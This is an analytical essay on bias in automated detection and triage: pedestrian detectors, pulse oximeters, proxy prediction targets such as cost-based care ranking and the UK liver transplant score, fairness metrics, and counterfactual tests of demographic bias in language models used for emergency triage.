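*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) reported that eight detectors missed 38.6% of darker-skinned pedestrians and 31.1% of lighter-skinned ones, a gap of 7.5 points. Almost all of this difference came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, with gaps of about 30 points each. The average gap across the other six was about 0.2 points. YOLOX and RetinaNet also missed exactly the same share of darker-skinned people, 38.78%, which would be a strange coincidence for two different networks and looks more like a processing error. The final version of the paper, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, replaced the 7.5-point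 gap, which some people still quote, with an average gap of 0.44 points.

The gap between children and adults remained in the final version, where the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. Every detector did worse on children. The most likely reason is size, since the pedestrians that detectors miss tend to be small in the image, whatever their age. Li and colleagues also checked whether the gap arose because they had so few children to test on. They discarded up to 80% of the adults, and the gap barely changed. This was almost bound to happen, because a random sample of adults should have about the same miss rate as the full set. To measure the effect of better training data, they would have had to retrain the detectors with more children.

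Darkness makes detection worse for everyone and adds a gap between the sexes. In the 2023 version, the average miss rate rose from about 20% by day for both sexes to 36.6% for men and 40.1% for women at night. The 3.5-point gap stays the same without the two suspect detectors, and detectors also missed women more often at night in the final version. The reason is unclear.

Detection also depends on a pedestrian's posture and which parts of the body are visible. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors were biased against people seen from the side, which is how a driver usually sees someone crossing the road. Hidden legs also caused more misses than a hidden head or upper body. With one detector, ALFNet, the miss rate was 28.7 points higher when the left ankle was out of sight. This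 weakness is serious because a parked vehicle hides the legs of an adult who is about to step out, and it may hide a small child completely.

### Why a missed detection isn't a crash

These miss rates are for single images, but a car takes many images a second. If a detector missed a child in 44% of images at random, it would miss her in ten images in a row only about 3 times in 10,000. Real misses aren't random, because whatever hides her in one image usually hides her in the next. But she usually becomes easier to see as she gets closer, so a weak detector usually detects her late.

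The delay matters more at higher speeds. Suppose a detector reliably finds a 1.7-metre adult from 60 metres away. A 1.1-metre child appears equally tall in the camera image at about 39 metres. At 25 mph, a car that takes half a second to start braking and then slows at 7 m/s² stops in 14 or 15 metres, so it would stop in time for either person. At 50 mph it needs about 47 metres, so it would stop for the adult but hit the child at roughly 24 mph.

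Tests of whole cars are closer to real driving, though most concern automatic braking in cars with human drivers. The IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, reports in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that such braking cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads. Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) reports that most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

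In the institute's experiment, Spivey and Watson (2024) drove a Honda, a Mazda and a Subaru at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road. They varied the street lighting and dressed the mannequin in black, white, a reflective jacket or reflective strips. Ionescu (2025) reports in *Study* that the Honda and the Mazda failed to stop for the mannequin when it wore the strips. Road workers wear such strips so that human drivers will see them, but this precaution could put them in more danger. The same happens to the motorcyclist in Goodall's example, whose helmet makes him the preferred target, although here nobody designed the system to have that effect.

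These studies do not show that robotaxis hit children more often than adults, relative to how often they encounter each group. The detectors tested are research models that use only cameras, whereas Waymo's cars also have radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo's crash data include too few injured pedestrians to determine whether such a difference exists. Detection tests are still useful because they can find a weakness before enough people have been hurt for it to appear in the statistics.

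### People the datasets leave out

*Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022) describes a researcher who tested a driving model on images of a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet. The model didn't recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should continue through the junction, where it would have hit her. This is one anecdote about one model, but it is hard to measure how often detectors miss wheelchair users, because the main public driving datasets, including Waymo's, don't label them separately and use only broad categories such as "pedestrian".

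Some researchers have built their own image collections. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes one with over 17,000 images, all taken indoors, and another with 5,819. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) added more than 28,000 outdoor images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, then trained seven detectors on them. The best detector overall, a version of YOLOX, had an average precision of 72.2% for people wheeling themselves, 44.1% for pedestrians without aids and 8.8% for cane users.

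The wheelchair result suggests that wheelchair users aren't inherently hard to recognise once a detector has been trained on enough examples. The figure for canes is less alarming than it looks, because the detectors often labelled cane users as ordinary pedestrians. A car would then still detect a person, but it might misjudge how long she needed to cross. A 3.5-metre lane takes 2.7 seconds to cross at a normal 1.3 metres a second and 4.4 seconds at 0.8.

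The dataset is also very different from real traffic. Graduate students played the disabled people, using three wheelchairs in one car park, and the camera stood on a 4-metre pole. A detector trained on this data might do no better than Moura's example when someone travels backwards.

### Oxygen readings that are too high

The best-documented sensor bias in medicine comes from a clip on the patient's finger. A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs more of the infrared, while blood without it absorbs more of the red. For each colour, the device divides the part of the signal that varies with the heartbeat by the steady part, then compares the two:

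*R* = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

It converts *R* into an oxygen level using a curve the manufacturer fitted to volunteers' measurements. A rough textbook version is oxygen (%) = 110 − 25*R*. The division doesn't completely cancel the effect of skin pigment, although in theory it should because pigment doesn't pulse. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, explains that pigment probably changes the relationship between transmitted light and oxygen. If pigment lowered *R* from 0.88 to 0.72, a patient whose real level was 88% would get a reading of 92%. A curve fitted mostly to light-skinned volunteers would produce the same error for everyone else.

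The teaching case quotes the best-known measurement, which Michael Sjoding and colleagues published in 2020. They compared oximeter readings with laboratory tests of blood from an artery. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the actual oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients. Doctors call this *occult hypoxemia*, a dangerously low oxygen level that the oximeter misses.

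Later studies mostly found smaller gaps in the same direction. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, hidden low oxygen occurred in 9.6% of readings from Black children and 5.8% of those from white children. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes a study of 26,603 intensive care patients that found rates of 6.2% for Black patients, 3.6% for white patients and 6.6% for Asian and American Indian patients. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* examined US veterans on ordinary wards and found that even after a blood test had confirmed one oximeter reading, later normal readings were less reliable for Black patients.

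The extent of the resulting extra harm is less certain. Patients with hidden low oxygen do worse than those without it, but *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found the evidence on unequal harm insufficient for firm conclusions. Few studies have traced the full sequence from a wrong reading to a worse outcome.

Suppose a Black woman with pneumonia has a real oxygen level of 87%, but the oximeter shows 94%. Her pulse is 96, she takes 20 breaths a minute and her temperature is 38.4°C. She needs blood tests and a chest X-ray, which makes her level 3 under the Emergency Severity Index. An oxygen reading below 92% should make the nurse consider level 2, but hers is 94% and none of her other vital signs crosses a cutoff, so she stays at level 3.

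Many British hospitals would use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS2), which adds points for each abnormal vital sign. She gets 1 point each for her pulse, her temperature and the false oxygen reading, a total of 3. Her real oxygen level would earn 3 points, raising the total to 5, the threshold for an urgent review by a clinician. She could miss that review even if the nurse followed both procedures perfectly.

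A machine-learning tool wouldn't necessarily do better. Suppose 15% of a hospital's patients are Black, the rest are white, and Sjoding's rates apply. A tool that used only the oxygen reading would estimate a 4.8% risk of hidden low oxygen for every patient with a reading between 92% and 96%. That estimate is correct on average but less than half the real risk for Black patients. Adding other vital signs might correct part of the error, provided the outcomes in the tool's training records weren't also biased.

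Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' readings wouldn't solve the problem. In a study of 151,070 patients that the skin-pigmentation review summarises, oximeters read 0.6 points too high on average for Black patients and 0.2 too low for white patients. The errors also varied more for Black patients, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points, compared with 6.3 for white patients. If the errors were normally distributed, readings would be at least 5 points too high for 31% of Black patients and 20% of white patients. Subtracting the 0.8-point difference from Black patients' readings would reduce their share only to 28%. Race is also a crude proxy for skin tone, so the correction would make some accurate readings less accurate.

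### What the US regulator has done

Researchers first reported the problem nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, tried to address it in 2013 by recommending laboratory tests that covered different skin tones. It proposed stronger recommendations in January 2025. RAPS, an association for regulatory specialists, reports that under the proposal manufacturers would test more people, classify their skin tone on the ten-step Monk scale and measure it objectively. They could combine data from real patients with laboratory tests in which volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen.

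Undark (2025) reports that manufacturers of oximeters already on sale could submit evidence of accuracy across skin tones, which the FDA would aim to review within 30 days. The device could then carry a statement on its label, and the FDA would list it online. This would let hospitals choose better devices without waiting for old ones to wear out.

According to Van Alstin's *FDA issues proposed guidance for improving reliability of pulse oximeters*, the FDA was due to finish the guidance in 2025. But the 2026 copy of the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is still marked as a draft and "Not for implementation". Even in final form, its recommendations wouldn't be binding. A hospital that buys triage software should therefore ask whether the software is fair and which oximeters will supply its readings.

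### Taking a pulse by camera

Some triage robots that must keep their distance from patients measure the pulse with a camera instead of a finger clip. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the face and changes the skin's colour very slightly, and software can count those changes. Melanin, the main pigment in skin, absorbs some of the light on its way in and out. The signal is therefore weaker in darker skin, and smoke, dim light or movement can more easily obscure it.

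The software also has to find the face before it can measure a pulse. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) labelled 16,256 images by perceived ethnicity and sex and found that face detectors did notably worse on Black people's faces. In any robot with weaknesses at both stages, even small losses add up. In an invented example, a robot that finds 95% of light-skinned faces and gets a usable pulse from 90% of those measures 86% of light-skinned casualties. If the rates for dark-skinned casualties are 90% and 80%, it measures only 72% of them.

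If a system like the Carnegie Mellon team's network filled these gaps, the medic could unknowingly get more guesses and fewer measurements for dark-skinned casualties. Radar should help because it detects chest movement, which doesn't depend on skin colour. The organisers of the DARPA Triage Challenge already had the actors' real heart rates, so they could have measured this bias with little extra work by also recording each actor's skin tone.

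### What narrows the gaps

Adding examples of neglected groups doesn't always close a gap in accuracy. The images that Wilson and colleagues used for training contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned pedestrians as darker-skinned ones. When they made errors on darker-skinned people count three times as much during training, precision at the stricter standard rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for that group and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people, so the gap shrank only from 6.3 points to 5.1. Leaving a group out can widen a gap. When Moussi and colleagues trained face detectors without one ethnic group at a time, excluding Black faces increased the disparity most.

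Developers can cheaply generate artificial images of disabled people. *WheelPose* (2024) does this for wheelchair users but warns that it could become an excuse not to include real wheelchair users. Moura shares this concern and adds that collecting more data about disabled people can expose them to surveillance and discrimination. Paying disabled volunteers to be filmed and giving them control over how developers use the images seems a reasonable answer to both concerns.

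Extra sensors can make up for a camera's weaknesses, although there is little direct evidence that they reduce bias. Lidar supplies its own light, so it should help at night, when cameras miss more women. It probably won't remove the gap for children, because a smaller body also reflects fewer laser pulses. Researchers don't seem to have published lidar miss rates by age, sex or skin tone, so these are predictions based on how the sensor works. Adding a sensor can also add another unbalanced dataset. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* reports that Kim and colleagues found this problem in detectors that combined ordinary and thermal cameras.

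Engineers can also let the software act on weaker evidence. In tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, ALFNet missed 60.6% of pedestrians at a confidence threshold of 75% and 34.1% at a threshold of 25%. A lower threshold causes more false alarms, the problem that led Uber to delay braking. A car could use the lower threshold only near schools, where it would protect children without having to recognise them as children.

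Regulators could require detectors to meet a minimum standard for each group, since an overall miss rate can hide poor performance on a small group. Children made up only 3% of the pedestrians whose age Li and colleagues labelled. A detector that missed 23.8% of the adults and every child would have an overall miss rate of 26%, compared with 24% at the children's actual miss rate. But checking a group properly takes a lot of data. Measuring a miss rate near 44% to within 2 percentage points would take about 2,400 children, four times as many as the study had.

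The standard should limit the share of each group that a detector misses, not the difference between groups. Li and colleagues found that the detector Cascade R-CNN missed about 5% of adults and 27% of children, while CSP missed about 38% and 50%. CSP has the smaller gap, so it would rank higher under a rule that rewarded only equality, even though it misses nearly twice as many children.

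## Bias from what a system is trained to predict

A triage tool with accurate sensors and plenty of data on every group can still be unfair if its developers train it to predict the wrong thing. Hospitals want to know who most needs help, but their records don't measure need directly. Developers therefore choose a *proxy target*, a measurable substitute for need, such as the cost of a patient's care or the urgency level a nurse chose. If the proxy follows need less closely in one group than in another, predicting it more accurately won't remove the bias.

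### Spending as a stand-in for illness

The best-known example is software used outside the emergency department to rank patients for extra care. US health systems run programmes that give people with complicated illnesses more attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so they use commercial software to decide whom to consider. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used tool at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Unusually for outsiders, the researchers could see the tool's inputs, its predictions and the patients' outcomes.

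The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so in effect a Black patient had to be sicker than a white one to get the same help. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney disease.

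The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and it did this about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations for the gap. Poorer patients may struggle to get to appointments or take time off work, and Black patients may trust doctors less or receive different treatment from them. Whatever the reason, a tool that predicted spending accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

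To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real tool could be expected to match that figure, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the very year the tool was trying to predict. A second experiment was more realistic. The researchers trained three new tools on the same records and changed only the target:

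| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the tool identified. The tool became better at finding ill patients, although it became worse at finding expensive ones, which is a worthwhile trade-off for a programme meant to help the ill.

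Doctors made the final decision for most patients but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Enrolling the same number of people with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers switched to a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the new target and the measure of bias both reflect illness. Counting illnesses is also imperfect, because the records include only those a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often, the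 true gap may have been larger. Still, the change was inexpensive and needed no information about race.

### A liver score that stops at five years

A target can also go wrong by stopping too soon. In March 2018 the UK introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS), which ranks most adults waiting for a liver by a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, defines the score as

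benefit = expected survival over five years with this donor's liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list

Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers previously went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. The national score covers livers from brain-dead donors, but centres still choose who gets a liver from a donor whose heart has stopped.

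Suppose a 65-year-old would live 0.7 years without a transplant and 12 years with one, while a 30-year-old would live 2.4 years without one and 35 years with one. The older patient would gain 11.3 years and the younger 32.6. But the score counts only the first five years, so the older patient's gain counts as 4.3 years and the younger's as 2.6, and the 65-year-old gets the liver. Counting ten years wouldn't change the order. The 30-year-old would rank first only if the score counted about 14 years or more.

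Researchers in Edinburgh found a similar pattern when they modelled the score using data from real patients assessed for transplants there. Patients aged 60 and over had about the same severity of liver disease as those aged 25 to 49, but the score's formulas predicted a median survival without a transplant of 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. With a transplant, the predicted medians were 1,599 and 1,573 days respectively, both close to the five-year maximum of 1,826. The older group's median benefit was therefore nearly twice as high, at 1,317 days compared with 706.

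Some of that difference may be justified. If older patients do die sooner on the waiting list, a scheme meant to prevent deaths should put them first. But the Edinburgh researchers warned that biases in the waiting-list data could distort these predictions, and the American and Eurotransplant systems don't rank people by age. Whether extra decades should count is a value judgement, but this scheme was already designed to rank patients by how much life they would gain, and five years is too short a period to measure that well for a 30-year-old.

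The designers used five years because they lacked longer-term data, according to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations. The organisations asked for the scheme to give more weight to later years and to count quality of life. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years, had become too ill to do anything but nap on the sofa. The score counts years like those as survival, so it gives no credit for relieving the illness. The tool in the hospital waiting room that ranked the woman with a kidney stone below the 84-year-old did not account for suffering either.

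The patient groups understood that the scheme had reduced deaths on the waiting list, but the official figures are less clear. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list ranged from 6% to 12% after the change, compared with 10% to 11% before it. The pandemic fell in the middle of the review period, so it is hard to say how much effect the score had.

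A formal review has since recommended changing the scheme. Its September 2025 draft proposed a score based on need, with measures of quality of life, an appeals process and no unadjusted use of age, according to PSC Support's *NLOS* response. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. It supported these changes but complained that adjustments agreed earlier had not been made for more than five years. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported that the review was complete and would now move to implementation. NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) was also helping to evaluate the changes so that they wouldn't disadvantage any patients. PSC Support wants centres to keep allocating some livers themselves, because younger patients depend partly on those livers until a new score replaces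 the old one.

### Organ failure and the chance of survival

Many crisis plans for the Covid-19 pandemic ranked patients partly by the SOFA organ-failure score. In 2021 Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues tested how well it predicted deaths among 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. SOFA overestimated the risk of death for Black patients and underestimated it for white patients. In a simulation of a common crisis plan, these errors kept 9.4% of Black patients out of the highest priority group.

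One likely cause is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. SOFA adds up to 4 points for high creatinine, whether the kidneys failed this week or ten years ago. Long-standing kidney disease is more common among Black Americans. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, 7% of Black patients and 3% of white patients had kidney failure in their records. Someone who has been stable on dialysis for years could therefore fall into a lower-priority band because of points meant for a new emergency. Leaving creatinine out of the score reduced the racial error in Ashana's study, but it would also hide some new cases of kidney failure. Comparing each patient's creatinine with their usual level would be better where a hospital has earlier results.

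### Learning from nurses' ratings

Many triage tools, including the ARTEMIS robot's, learn from the acuity levels that nurses gave past patients, because nearly every emergency visit has one. The tools can therefore learn the nurses' biases too. In the Californian hospitals that Sax and colleagues studied, for example, nurses were more likely to under-triage Black patients than white ones.

*Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (Coggan, Bischops and colleagues, 2025) found similar differences among children. The researchers analysed 339,400 emergency visits to a Boston children's hospital between 2019 and 2024. They matched visits by Black or Hispanic children with visits by white children who had similar complaints, first vital signs, insurance and home neighbourhoods, among many other details.

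On the Emergency Severity Index, where level 1 is the most urgent, Black children had 30% lower odds of getting level 2 than matched white children, and Hispanic children had 31% lower odds. Both groups had more than twice the odds of getting level 4. If nurses rated 30% of white children level 2, for example, 30% lower odds would mean they gave that rating to about 23% of Black children. Girls had 17% lower odds of getting level 2 than boys. The researchers found no significant differences at level 1.

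Decisions about who to admit to hospital followed the same pattern. The racial gaps were generally widest among children with normal vital signs, for whom staff have to rely more on their own judgement. The gaps were also clear among children with public insurance but absent among those with private insurance.

Among children already at level 2, Black children had 14% lower odds of admission than white children. If nurses had simply underrated Black children, those who still reached level 2 should have been unusually ill, and doctors should have admitted them more often than white children. Perhaps doctors had the same bias as the nurses, or the records missed real differences in how ill the children were. The study had no independent measure of who needed a hospital bed, so it is unclear which explanation is right, and some white children may also have been admitted unnecessarily.

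Coggan and colleagues then trained a model on the first three and a half years of records to predict admissions, and tested it on the following year. Using only what staff knew at the start of a visit, it had a high AUC of 0.92. This measures how well the model ranked children by whether doctors would admit them, and those decisions may have been biased. The model relied most on the acuity level the nurse assigned. A non-urgent level lowered its estimate more for Black and Hispanic children, and an urgent level raised it more for white children. The researchers concluded that models trained on biased data will apply the bias to future patients. This seems likely, though they didn't measure how many children the model would have misjudged as a result.

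Developers can train a system to predict later outcomes, such as death or admission to intensive care, instead of nurses' ratings. This is usually an improvement, but treatment also affects these outcomes. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma had died less often because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have denied these patients the treatment that had kept others like them alive.

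### Does software narrow the gap?

If bias is worst where staff have the most discretion, showing nurses a risk estimate based on a patient's vital signs and history might reduce it. Hinson, Levin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence*, present this kind of support as improving equity at several sites. Andrew Taylor, a co-author, also led the multisite study of nurses using AI advice.

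This is the most direct evidence available, but it is a brief report. Three of its seven authors, including both who led the data analysis, worked for Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, a medical technology company. Researchers with no stake in the technology should repeat the work before hospitals rely on it.

They should also look beyond the levels nurses assign. Suppose 30% of white patients and 23% of Black patients got level 2 before a hospital introduced the software, and 27% of each did afterwards. The gap in ratings would be gone, but if Black patients arrived sicker on average, nurses could still be missing more of their emergencies. Narrower gaps in missed emergencies and in waits for treatment would be much better evidence.

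### Three ways to measure fairness

Checking a tool for bias requires deciding what should be equal between groups. The three most common answers are:

- **Calibration:** a given risk score means the same thing in every group, so a score of 20% is right on average for patients of any race or age.
- **Equal error rates:** the tool misses the same share of true emergencies in each group and raises false alarms for the same share of everyone else.
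- **Equal selection rates:** the tool flags the same share of each group as urgent.

Suppose a hospital tests a tool on 1,000 older patients, of whom 200 have true emergencies, and 1,000 younger patients, of whom 100 do. In each group, the tool catches 80% of the emergencies, and half of its alerts are correct. (For a yes-or-no alert, being correct equally often in both groups is the nearest equivalent of calibration.) The tool therefore correctly flags 160 older patients and 80 younger ones, and it raises 160 false alarms for older patients and 80 for younger ones. These false alarms affect 20% of the 800 older patients without an emergency and 8.9% of the 900 younger ones. The tool also flags 32% of all the older patients and 16% of all the younger ones.

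Better engineering can't remove this conflict unless it makes the tool almost perfect. Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If *p* is the share of a group with true emergencies, *v* the share of alerts that are right and *s* the share of emergencies the tool catches, then

false alarm rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *s*

For the older patients this is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for the younger 0.111 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.089. When *v* and *s* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false alarm rates must also differ, unless the tool never raises a false alarm or never catches anyone.

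Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). The main idea takes only a few lines. If a score is calibrated, its average in each group equals the share of people who are ill, here 20% and 10%. Now suppose the ill have the same average score, *a*, in both groups, and the well have the same average score, *b*. Then

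0.2*a* + 0.8*b* = 0.2
0.1*a* + 0.9*b* = 0.1

The only solution is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which means the tool gives every ill patient a risk of 100% and every well patient a risk of 0%. A tool that makes any mistakes can satisfy all three conditions only if illness is equally common in both groups.

### Which measure matters when a miss can kill

Both proofs followed a dispute about software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In court, a false alarm can keep someone in jail. In triage, a false alarm usually means the patient sees a doctor sooner and perhaps has an unnecessary test, while a missed emergency can be fatal. Equal false alarm rates therefore matter much less in a hospital than in a courtroom, although false alarms still delay everyone else in the queue.

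Forcing other things to be equal can cost lives. The table shows what would happen to the 2,000 patients if the tool's scores for the ill and the well formed bell curves of equal width in each group:

| What the hospital does | Emergencies missed, older | Emergencies missed, younger | False alarms, older | False alarms, younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the tool as it is | 40 | 20 | 160 | 80 |
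| Equalises false alarm rates with a stricter cutoff for older patients | 74 | 20 | 71 | 80 |
| Flags 24% of each group | 60 | 11 | 100 | 151 |

The stricter cutoff would miss 34 more emergencies among older patients and benefit only the people waiting behind them. The hospital could instead loosen the cutoff for younger patients, which would catch 11 more emergencies but add 100 false alarms. Equalizing selection rates would keep the total number of alerts the same but miss 11 more emergencies overall, because it would move alerts away from the group with more illness.

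The most important number for triage is therefore the share of true emergencies the tool misses in each group. The tool should have a good chance of detecting a heart attack whatever the patient's race, sex or age. As with pedestrian detectors, the standard should set a maximum miss rate for every group rather than limit the difference between groups.

Calibration matters too, because without it the same cutoff corresponds to different real risks for different people. If the tool doubles the estimated risk of white patients only, a cutoff of 6% admits white patients to the urgent queue at a real risk of 3% and Black patients at 6%. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argued in 2018 that decision-makers should generally apply one cutoff to accurate risk estimates, even if error rates then differ. Their argument has force because separate cutoffs, though they can equalise miss rates, treat two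 patients in equal danger differently.

But a calibrated tool can still be nearly useless. Suppose it gave all 1,000 younger patients a risk of 10%. That would be correct on average, since 100 of them have emergencies, but at a cutoff of 15% the tool would miss all 100. A hospital should check both whether a tool is calibrated and how many emergencies it misses. If a calibrated tool misses too many emergencies in one group, the best remedy is to measure that group more accurately, for example with oximeters that work on darker skin. Until better measurements are available, the hospital can lower the cutoff for everyone and accept more false alarms.

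Equal selection rates are a poor goal for triage because some groups are sicker than others. But when a tool selects fewer people than expected from a group that other evidence shows to be sicker, someone should check what it was trained to predict. A calibration test against cost would have revealed little wrong with the software that Obermeyer and colleagues examined.

Error rates have the same weakness. Suppose 100 Black children and 100 white children have true emergencies, and nurses rated 80 of the Black children and 90 of the white children urgent. A tool that learned from those ratings might catch 90% of the children rated urgent in each group and pass a test for equal miss rates. If it also misses every child the nurses missed, it catches 81 of the white children with true emergencies and only 72 of the Black children. To find the difference, the hospital would have to follow the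 children rated non-urgent and see who came back sicker.

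## Bias in language models that triage patients

Hospitals can correct some biased tools by changing what they predict, as the maker of the spending-based software did. A general-purpose large language model has no single prediction target to change. It learns from an enormous amount of text, absorbs the prejudices in it, and can suggest a triage level without having trained on triage records. Nobody can inspect the model to see what it associates with being a woman, Black or homeless. But researchers can give it the same case twice, changing only the patient's sex, race or housing status, and compare its answers. This is hard to do with a nurse, who would remember the first case.

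### What a flip rate leaves out

A counterfactual swap test of a triage model might change a 59-year-old man with chest pain to a woman and leave the rest of the case alone. The flip rate measures how often such a change alters the acuity level, but not which sex gets the less urgent level. Suppose 120 of 1,000 pairs flip. If the woman gets the less urgent level in 60 of them and the man in the other 60, neither sex is worse off on average. If the split is 82 to 38, the woman gets the less urgent level in a net 44 of every 1,000 pairs. The flip rate also doesn't separate bias from chance. Language models can answer the same question differently, so researchers should also run some cases twice with nothing changed.

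The test assumes that both versions should get the same triage level. This assumption is usually reasonable, because the Emergency Severity Index has no rules based on race or sex. But lower abdominal pain in a young woman may be a sign of a pregnancy outside the womb, a potentially fatal condition that a man can't have.

### Race and sex

In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2024), Omar, Soffer and colleagues had one model write 500 emergency cases and gave them to nine others. Each case came in 24 versions, one without social details and 23 with a label such as Black, homeless, transgender or high-income. The nine models answered four questions about each version, for a total of 432,000 answers.

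A study published in 2025 tested nine language models on 1,000 cases and collected more than 1.7 million answers. Labels describing the patient had little effect on triage. Across all the models, calling a patient Black, homeless, Native American or transgender raised the urgency score by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the question allowed only "urgent" or "non-urgent", which would hide a move from triage level 2 to level 3. The labels affected other decisions more. GPT-4o recommended mental health assessments far more often for homeless patients, and models tended to order more scans for rich patients and no further tests for poor ones. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports much the same pattern in all nine models.

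Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied race and sex together in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, first released as a preprint in 2025. They wrote 12 versions of the cases of about 190 real patients from Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. The largest gap came from GPT-4o-mini, which gave Native Hawaiian women an average triage level of 2.38 and White men 3.05, about two-thirds of a level less urgent. Lee and colleagues conclude that White men consistently received the lowest priority, but their averages support this for only three of the seven models, including one where White men tied for last. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave White men one of the highest average priorities.

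Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, concentrated on sex and used far more patients from the same hospital. They made 9,346 pairs, changing the patient's sex and first name, and asked five models for an ESI level. The last two columns below follow from the flip rates and the ratios they report:

| Model | Flip rate | Woman rated less urgent, per 1,000 pairs | Man rated less urgent, per 1,000 pairs |
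|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 52 | 47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 67 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 82 | 38 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 61 | 66 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 210 | 228 |

One of Young and Matthews's own experiments suggests that much of the flipping is chance, although they treat all five flip rates as evidence that the models are sensitive to gender. They deleted the name, age and sex from every case, which should leave two identical texts in each pair. Gemini's flip rate fell to 0.5%, about the same as when they gave it unchanged cases twice. But DeepSeek still flipped on 11.9% of pairs, Mistral on 13.5% and Nemotron on 63.5%. These three models apparently change their answers about that often whoever the patient is, though this isn't certain because Young and Matthews measured run-to-run variation directly only for Gemini.

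DeepSeek's bias is still real, because random flips would favour neither sex. Its flips split evenly when the personal details were deleted, but about 68% went against women when the details were included. For chest pain, the split was 91 to 10 against women. The bias also went against women with abdominal pain, even though there is a medical reason to be more worried about a woman with that symptom. Nemotron flips nearly four times as often as DeepSeek but shows much less bias between the sexes. Using it would make a patient's place in the queue depend partly on chance.

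A calibration check would have missed DeepSeek's bias, because at each triage level the model assigned, the shares of men and women the hospital later admitted differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

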